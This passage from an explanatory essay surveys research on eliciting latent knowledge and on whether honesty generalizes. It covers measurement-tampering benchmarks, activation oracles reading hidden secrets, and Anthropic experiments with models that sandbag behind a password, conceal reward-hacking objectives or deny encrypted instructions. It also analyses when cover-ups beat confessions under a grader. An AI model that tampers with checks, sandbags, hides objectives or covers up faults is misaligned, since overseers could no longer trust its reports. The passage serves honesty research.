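The last row is the human simulator, which receives the same verdict as a truthful reporter with a mistaken belief. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence of the model's knowledge that doesn't come from asking it, such as its moves in the proposed chess test. Alpaca's improvement after fine-tuning is partial evidence of this kind, since it suggests that the model already had the right answers when it gave the popular ones. But Alpaca may originally have answered as the general public would, which is not necessarily how its raters would answer.

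### Questions that no writer could answer

Expert writing in the training data can correct popular errors only where some expert has written the correction. Joshi and colleagues accept that, if their hypothesis is right, models couldn't generalize truthfully to a context in which the training data contain no true statements. In the arithmetic experiment, the model could answer truthfully for a new author on the fourth operator only because other reliable authors had used that operator's true meaning.

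A capable predictor may still work out an answer that no author gave, as the SmartVault's predictor does when it tracks the theft. Whether the model states this answer when it writes as a reliable author depends on how it represents reliability. It might represent reliable authors as people whose claims match the world. That description is short if the model already represents the world well, and it would lead the model to state its own conclusion even where no person could know it.

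However, this description predicts the training text badly on open questions. When careful writers discuss something nobody has established, they say that it is unknown or offer a guess. A model that predicted the right answer would often get the next words wrong, so pretraining favours a more exact description, in which careful writers state the truth *if* they were in a position to know it. A model that writes like them would say that it can't tell whether the diamond has gone, even though it had worked out that the diamond was stolen. TruthfulQA would count that answer as truthful because it asserts nothing false.

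Researchers can now study this with models whose training text ends at a known date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes similar models and measures how much probability they assign to descriptions of historical events. The probability begins to fall for events around the date the training text ends and stays lower for later events. This is expected, because no one could have inferred most of these events from earlier text, so the result doesn't show what a model does with a conclusion it has reached.

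These models would allow a practical version of the test with medieval astronomy books, using a claim that the old text supports but most of its careful writers rejected. Continental drift is a possible example for a model trained only on text up to 1930. Most geologists then dismissed it, although the matching coastlines and fossils were already in print. If the model predicts unseen fossil finds as though the continents had once been joined, but answers that they have always been where they are now, it is repeating the geologists' view instead of reporting its own conclusion.

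An answer in favour of continental drift would be harder to interpret, because Alfred Wegener and a few others had argued for drift in print and the model might be repeating them. Modern text can also slip into a historical collection, for example in a later introduction to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* treats a correct answer about an event after the cutoff as a sign of such leakage. A correct answer about drift would therefore be weak evidence unless the researchers had searched the training text for statements of the idea.

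## Does honesty learned on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones?

Developers can check some of a model's answers, and they hope the honesty it learns there extends to answers nobody can check. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano proposed a test with a model that has read plenty of English and French but few translations between them. The model has to understand French to predict French text. Researchers can ask it in English about French sentences and see whether it reports what it understands.

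### An empty cell in a grid

They would first divide knowledge of French into a few kinds, such as grammar, literal meaning and tone. They would pretend that they can look up grammar and meanings in reference books but have no way to judge tone. They would then fine-tune the model to answer questions about grammar and meaning accurately, and ask it whether a writer sounds angry or sad. Christiano drew the situation as a grid, an idea he took from a talk by the AI researcher John Schulman:

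| | Grammar | Literal meaning | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses this knowledge to predict text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its answers about it are accurate | Yes, through fine-tuning | Yes, through fine-tuning | ? |

Training covers five of the six cells, and the experiment measures whether the model also answers well in the sixth without being trained on it. The model already uses tone to predict the next word, so a failure wouldn't mean that it lacks the skill. Bilingual speakers would grade the answers about tone. Tone may be harder than grammar, so Christiano advised comparing two models on the same kind of question, one trained on it and one not, rather than comparing the scores for tone and grammar.

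He guessed that this plain version would fail, and that extra training for plausibility would help. Suppose a rater who speaks no French asks whether an author is angry or sad, and the model replies that *en colère* means "angry". The rater can tell that this doesn't answer the question. If raters reward only replies that look like answers, the remaining models either tell the truth about tone or bluff well. Since the model already has to be accurate about grammar and meaning, telling the truth about tone may be the easier of the two to learn. Raters could add stricter checks, such as comparing the claimed tone with the literal meaning or asking about the same phrase in several contexts.

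A human simulator can pass such checks too, because it gives whatever answer the raters would believe. Plausibility training can therefore favour the truth only through the accurate answers in the other columns.

Christiano wanted only three to five kinds of knowledge because he thought the real problem also has few steps. Networks usually generalize better from a thousand kinds. The real problem goes from questions people answer quickly, to questions they answer after careful thought, to questions where careful people make mistakes that a thorough analysis catches, to questions people never get right. Developers can watch a model take the earlier steps, but there are too few of them to establish a pattern for the step to questions people never get right.

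His main worry about the design was that the pretraining text contains passages close to honest answers about French sentences, but not passages close to convincing bluffs. A model might therefore answer honestly about tone because it has read honest answers, which would not help on subjects that no person understands. He suggested games as a cleaner test, because a model could learn to play StarCraft without reading anything about it. Researchers could then train it to explain what is going on in the game.

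He also expected such experiments to run into more ordinary failures long before they produced a model that tells people what they want to hear. If models did generalize well, he would conclude that this instrumental policy was the main remaining reason for pessimism. If they didn't, researchers could study the problem straight away. He was sceptical of excusing a bad result by saying that smarter models will do better, because the models in the experiment already have the knowledge they fail to report.

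The experiment needs bilingual speakers who know the answers to the held-out questions and can grade them, so a model that predicts what a bilingual speaker would say scores as well as one that reports what it has worked out. Every test that researchers have run since has the same limitation. What a test can rule out depends on who knew the answers and whether the model could have learned to predict what that person would say.

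### From third grade to college

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested how well training on easy questions carries over to hard ones. They took questions from four public sets: school science, high-school and college science, multi-step general knowledge, and arithmetic word problems. They sorted the questions as easy or hard in seven ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most of their experiments used Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They either gave the model a few worked examples in the prompt or used 160 training questions to fit a linear probe to its activations or lightly fine-tune it.

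Weak-to-strong experiments measure a student against its weak supervisor. Hase and colleagues instead measured training on easy questions against no training at all:

share recovered = (accuracy after easy questions − accuracy with no training) / (accuracy after hard questions − accuracy with no training),

with all three accuracies measured on hard questions. If the model gets 40% right with no training, 58% after easy questions and 60% after hard ones, easy questions recover 90% of the gap. (These three figures are invented.) In the experiments the share usually fell between 70% and 100%, and it was about the same for models of 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

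The share of the gap recovered fell when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college science, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade examples still recovered 57%.

Training on easy questions can even work better than training on hard ones. Hase and colleagues assumed that people mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones, and found that easy training questions gave better results on hard college questions once about 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong. Developers who leave out questions they can't label reliably also remove many of the mistakes that favour a human simulator.

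They suspect that a few easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, perhaps through something like the truth direction that Marks and Tegmark found. They also tested whether the examples merely teach the answer format. Trivially simple examples in the right format did not have the same effect, so the content matters.

This rules out one kind of simulator, a model that has learned to answer as a bright third-grader would. Such a model would fail college questions, and the models tested mostly didn't. But the people who wrote the third-grade answers knew more than third-graders, so the models could have learned to answer as a textbook would, and a textbook would also get the college questions right. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only questions for which people have reliable answers, and that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific problems. They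 also couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test questions, with answers, in their pretraining text.

### A voice from the internet

When the held-out questions resemble ordinary text, good results may be little evidence of what a model has learned to do. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) collected 69 pairs of training and test sets to examine this. They used reward models, which read an instruction and two responses and pick the better response.

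In many of the pairs, the training and test tasks are very different. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to judge Python programs was 84% accurate at judging answers about US history, which could suggest that it had learned a general idea of following instructions. Other pairs test this directly. In one, the instruction forbids something and mentions that the responder would get $100 for doing it anyway. After training on a mixture of ordinary instructions and exam questions, the model often preferred the response that broke the instruction to get the money. It also favoured answers containing common human misconceptions and typical errors of reasoning, and it preferred the right answer when an instruction asked for a wrong one.

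The trained model was capable of doing better, since models trained directly on the test material got nearly everything right in most cases. To see what it had learned instead, Clymer and colleagues compared it with an untrained rule that picks whichever response the language model assigns the higher probability as text. The trained model agreed with that rule on 70% of the test examples, more often than it was right (66%).

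The model might have learned that good responses are usually more probable in the training data and used that as a shortcut elsewhere. If so, the overlap should have been largest where the shortcut worked best in training, but the correlation between the two was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues lean towards the explanation that fine-tuning most easily picks up features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable character, though they consider their evidence for this weak.

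Neither a truthful reporter nor a simulator of the raters would take the $100, because nobody who wrote the training labels would approve. The model had apparently learned to favour text that a typical person online might write. Christiano expected this sort of ordinary failure to come first, and the comparison between translating and simulating leaves it out. Larger models were better at generalising between distant subjects, but on average they did no better on the pairs designed to expose such failures. They also more often made the same mistakes as the untrained rule.

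Clymer and colleagues then made a benchmark from 15 of the hardest pairs and tried seven methods of training on them. They scored each by

(accuracy after training − accuracy of the untrained rule) / accuracy after training on the test material,

averaged over the pairs. The ceiling on this scale was about 48%. Ordinary light fine-tuning scored 4%, the same as contrast-consistent search. The best method, which uses the difference between the average activations for good and bad responses, scored 12%. Even that method was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15.

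These were 2023 models, and models that write answers may generalize differently from models that judge them. A more lasting limit, Clymer and colleagues point out, is that a model could pass all of their tests by imitating human judgment. They suggest testing models on a task where language models already outperform people, such as predicting the next word of a text.

### A vault written in Python

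In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned the SmartVault into short computer programs, with measurements made by code in place of human answers. Each program creates a vault that contains a diamond, and then a protector and a robber act on it. At the end, three print statements report the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's description mentions a diamond. In one program, the robber swaps the diamond for a rock that is just as hard. The protector has meanwhile rewritten the code that reports shine and the code that produces the description, so all three measurements indicate a diamond.

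The true answer is whether the diamond is still in the list when the program finishes, which a computer checks without relying on a rater's beliefs. The three measurements stand in for the rater, because the training labels record them and they can be made to give false results.

The training data contain 5,000 simple programs in which the measurements never mislead. Another 20,000 programs include harder actions, and in 10% of them all three measurements report a diamond that is no longer there. The model learns to predict the measurements on both kinds of program, much as the SmartVault's predictor learns to forecast footage. Researchers then try to build a classifier that separates real diamonds from fake ones, without using the true answers for the harder programs. The classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a real diamond above a fake one.

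The simplest approach is to fine-tune a model on the trustworthy programs and hope it generalizes to the others, which is a small-scale version of the naive training strategy. A variant uses only the trustworthy programs to fit a probe to the activations of the model that has learned to predict measurements. Those activations must contain a direction for "all three measurements are positive", because the model had to compute this. On the trustworthy programs, this direction gives the same answers as the truth.

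Four methods beat the simplest approaches on the vault programs, but a classifier trained on the truth still did better. Roger and colleagues call that gap large in their discussion and small in their summary.

In a second dataset of stories, an AI system has to reach a profit target and may deceive the auditors instead. A probe fitted to the trustworthy stories scored well below 50% on the others, because some feature it had learned to associate with success was more common in the faked successes than in the real ones. A classifier trained on the true labels separated the real successes from the faked ones almost perfectly.

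The best method on the stories, though still far from perfect, used failed attempts at tampering. If the bank's website shows the profit but the bank's staff deny it, something has probably interfered with one of the checks. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish cases where the checks conflict from cases where they can be trusted, then applied it to cases where all the checks are positive. The method needs failed attempts that resemble the successful ones, and a skilled robber may not leave any.

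In another set, the model sees a description of a programming task, some tests and a function, and predicts whether the function passes. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first would pass tests of 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. No method came close to a classifier trained on the truth, and the simplest methods did best. Roger and colleagues note that a model may be able to predict the test results without working out whether the function is correct. It could simulate each test and never consider other inputs, in which case it would have no latent knowledge for a reporter to pass on.

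The vault comes closer to Christiano's game proposal than the language tests do, because people haven't written much about who has stolen which object from a Python list. But the language model had only 350 million parameters, and hand-written templates produced all the code, which may contain patterns that real tampering wouldn't. In the stories, GPT-4 both wrote the plots and decided what had truly happened, so a model could pass by reading them as GPT-4 does. Roger and colleagues withheld the true labels from training but used them to decide which methods to present, which developers faced with a real vault couldn't do.

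### Training a second model to read the first

In all of these tests, one network holds the knowledge, and a probe or the network's own fine-tuned output reports it. Other work trains a second language model as the reporter. The second model takes the first model's activations and a question in English as input, and writes an answer.

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) made the training data by giving a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and then an ordinary message, such as a question about the colour of the sky. They recorded the model's activations, and OpenAI's o1-preview wrote questions and answers about how the model would behave, such as what its goal is. The reporter, which they call a decoder, started as a copy of the model it reads. They fine-tuned it on 16,732 such examples to give the right answers from the activations.

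Early versions of the decoder often failed on new material. Activations recorded over the instruction contain its words in an easily recovered form, so a decoder can extract "pirate" and answer from that. Pan and colleagues therefore often withheld these activations and supplied only those from the message about the sky. The later activations still carry traces of the instruction, because the model uses earlier words when it processes later ones.

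The shortcut, which the later literature calls text inversion, matters because it closely resembles the human simulator. The reporter reconstructs what the model read and answers as any reader would, much as a human simulator reconstructs the footage and says what a viewer would conclude. To catch it, a test has to ask about something that a reader of the input couldn't work out.

One of Pan and colleagues' tests doesn't meet that condition. They recorded activations from phrases like "players such as LeBron James" and asked the decoder which sport he plays. Across six kinds of fact, the decoder averaged 32.2 percentage points above linear probes. But the decoder is a language model that can link James to basketball, so it only had to identify his name from the activations.

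Their test with hidden characters is better. They told a model to pretend to be a particular scientist and then gave it unrelated requests. The decoder received only the activations from the user's messages, which don't mention the scientist, while GPT-4 received the full conversation, including the model's replies. The decoder was 18.7 points more accurate than GPT-4 at identifying the scientist. Its lead was only 2.7 points when the characters included politicians and fictional figures, which made them easier to tell apart. In one case, a reply about a codebreaker fitted both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, and only the activations distinguished them.

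Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such reporters on about a million examples. They used Pan and colleagues' data, seven sets of yes-or-no questions (one of them asks whether a statement is true), and a task that needs no labels, in which the reporter predicts the words just before or after the ones whose activations it receives. To insert an activation *v* into the reporter at a position where the reporter's own activation is *h*, they used

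*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h* before adding it, so activations from any layer arrive at a similar strength.

They then applied the oracles to models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Some of these models give hints about a word without stating it, and others follow an encoded instruction without revealing it. The oracles had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. They found the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside a model, and the encoded instruction 59% of the time, against 52%. On two of three tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best method using only the model's text. That method simply starts the user's next message with something like "The secret is" and lets the model finish the sentence.

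The secret word appears nowhere in the prompt, so an oracle can't find it just by reconstructing the prompt. This is good evidence that a reporter trained on ordinary, checkable questions can report something that only the model's internals contain. But the researchers chose the secrets, and nobody holds mistaken beliefs about them, so an oracle that reported what people believe would have no popular wrong answer to give. The oracle's training offers little guidance on questions that do have a popular wrong answer, because people can check the statements in its true-or-false data. The oracle also starts as a copy of the model it reads, so it has that model's knowledge of people. Christiano analysed this situation as weight sharing.

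Oracles remain hard to use. According to a March 2026 critique, they invent details, give vague answers that no evidence could contradict, and are hard to evaluate because of text inversion. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix these problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, and blamed much of the vagueness on Pan and colleagues' data. The questions in that data often ask for details that the activations may not contain, which rewards guessing.

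Bauer and colleagues base their replacement questions on the written reasoning of the model they want to interpret. Another language model cuts the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second half. The question has to be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on it. These questions raised the score on a new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. With activations from several layers and some smaller changes, it reached 0.435. The score for not inventing details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The researchers call the gains in capability marginal and those in convenience substantial.

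Other findings by Bauer and colleagues bear on whether oracles read the model at all. On questions about why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, an oracle given only the last activation scored 1.26 out of 5. Given the last 50, it scored 2.10, better than the original model did when asked the same question with the full text. So the oracle had an advantage over a careful reader of the text in at least one case, though both scores are low. In many settings, people could reach the same insight by reading the model's written reasoning. And when they trained oracles further on particular tasks, the results never consistently beat a simple linear probe.

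A simple way to reduce invented answers is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if it comes up at least eight times. On the secret-word task this kept 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those were right, compared with 46.6% without the filter. The filter works because guesses vary, so it would miss a reporter that had learned to say what people believe and gave the same wrong answer every time.

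Bauer and colleagues expect a newer method, natural language autoencoders, to provide better basic training for oracles. One model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description, so the training needs no human answers. The method resembles the largest group of prizewinning proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, which rewarded answers that help a second system guess the predictor's activations. The counterexample to those proposals also applies here in principle, because a description can encode the information in its choice of words without being true.

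### Teaching dishonest models to own up

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, asked the question most directly. They worked at Anthropic with models that say things they apparently know to be false, and they allowed themselves no labels from the situations they tested. They could train a model to be honest about unrelated matters, and then measure whether it became honest here. They used five settings, and in each they had their own way of knowing the truth:

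| Setting | What the model does | How the researchers know better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers wrongly if the user seems to intend harm | It answers the same question correctly if the user doesn't |
| Password | A fine-tuned copy solves maths problems badly unless the prompt contains a password | It solves them with the password |
| Secret instruction | A fine-tuned copy obeys an encrypted instruction and denies that there is one | They wrote the instruction |
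| Hidden objective | A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 exploits flaws in reward models and conceals this | They trained it to |
| MASK | Claude Sonnet 3.7 makes false statements under pressure from its prompt | It answers differently without the pressure |

Wang and colleagues generated about 10,000 training prompts that instruct a model to deceive. One tells a car mechanic's assistant to play down dangerous faults. When the user asks whether the assistant has deceptive instructions, or whether its last answer was honest, the assistant in the training data admits everything. The topics are unrelated to ciphers or maths problems, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the data resemble the MASK prompts.

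Honesty training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that announced a special mode in which the model says only what is true raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on ordinary code, instructions or web text did much less, so the gain did not come only from further training disrupting a fragile habit of lying. With the best combination, honesty was near or above 80% for the secret instruction, MASK and harm pressure. In the password setting, the model recovered 58% of its unlocked performance. It did worst on the hidden objective, where training alone reached 36% and prompting alone 10%.

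Elaborate methods did no better. Wang and colleagues tried to teach the models a separate, always honest character, but this character sometimes lied, and training it made the ordinary assistant more honest too. To detect lies, they showed a model a transcript of its own statements and asked whether it contained falsehoods. This method rated a lie as more likely to contain falsehoods than an honest statement 82% of the time, and 88% after honesty training. They dropped truth probes, which did badly in early trials.

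The encrypted instruction is the best test of latent knowledge among these settings. A person reading the conversation sees only scrambled letters, but the model must be able to read them, because it follows the instruction. If it answered as an uninformed observer would, it would say that it can't tell what the text means. After honesty training, it often translated the instruction instead. A model can therefore learn to report something its overseer doesn't know, at least when researchers have recently given it a habit of denying that knowledge.

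The password setting is harder to interpret, because a model that usually gets a problem wrong may not know its answer is wrong when it gives it. Wang and colleagues had the model play a user replying to its own solutions. The simulated user pointed out an error in 77% of the wrong solutions, but also objected to 40% of the correct ones.

For harm pressure, the password setting and MASK, the researchers established what the model knew by asking it under other conditions. A model that gave its raters' opinion under every condition would look honest by this method. In the other two settings, the researchers planted the knowledge, so they could test only for something that people already knew. A tendency to drop a pretence carried over from the mechanic to the cipher, which is useful but isn't the same as a tendency to contradict what everyone believes.

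Wang and colleagues didn't test whether their methods would still work as part of a model's reward. OpenAI tried rewarding honesty directly in 2025, with a technique it called confessions. After giving its main answer, the model writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. A grader scores this account only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting that it cheated doesn't lower the model's reward. OpenAI argues that the model will confess honestly as long as admitting a fault is the easiest way to earn the reward.

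The argument depends on how often the grader detects cover-ups. Suppose an honest confession earns a reward of 1, while a cover-up earns 1 if undetected and 0 if detected. If the grader detects a fraction *d* of cover-ups, covering up earns 1 − *d* on average. At *d* = 0.3, honesty has a clear advantage. At *d* = 0 the two earn the same, so which one training favours depends on inductive bias, as it does for reporters that answer questions about the diamond. Inductive bias may well favour honesty, since inventing a consistent cover story takes more work than describing what happened.

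This works less well when the model's fault was repeating something its grader also believes. The model then needs no cover story, because it can say "My answer was correct", which is short, consistent with everything the grader knows, and earns full marks. If it instead confessed that it gave the popular answer while its own calculations favoured another, it would have to convince the grader that the popular answer was wrong, or lose the reward for an honest confession.
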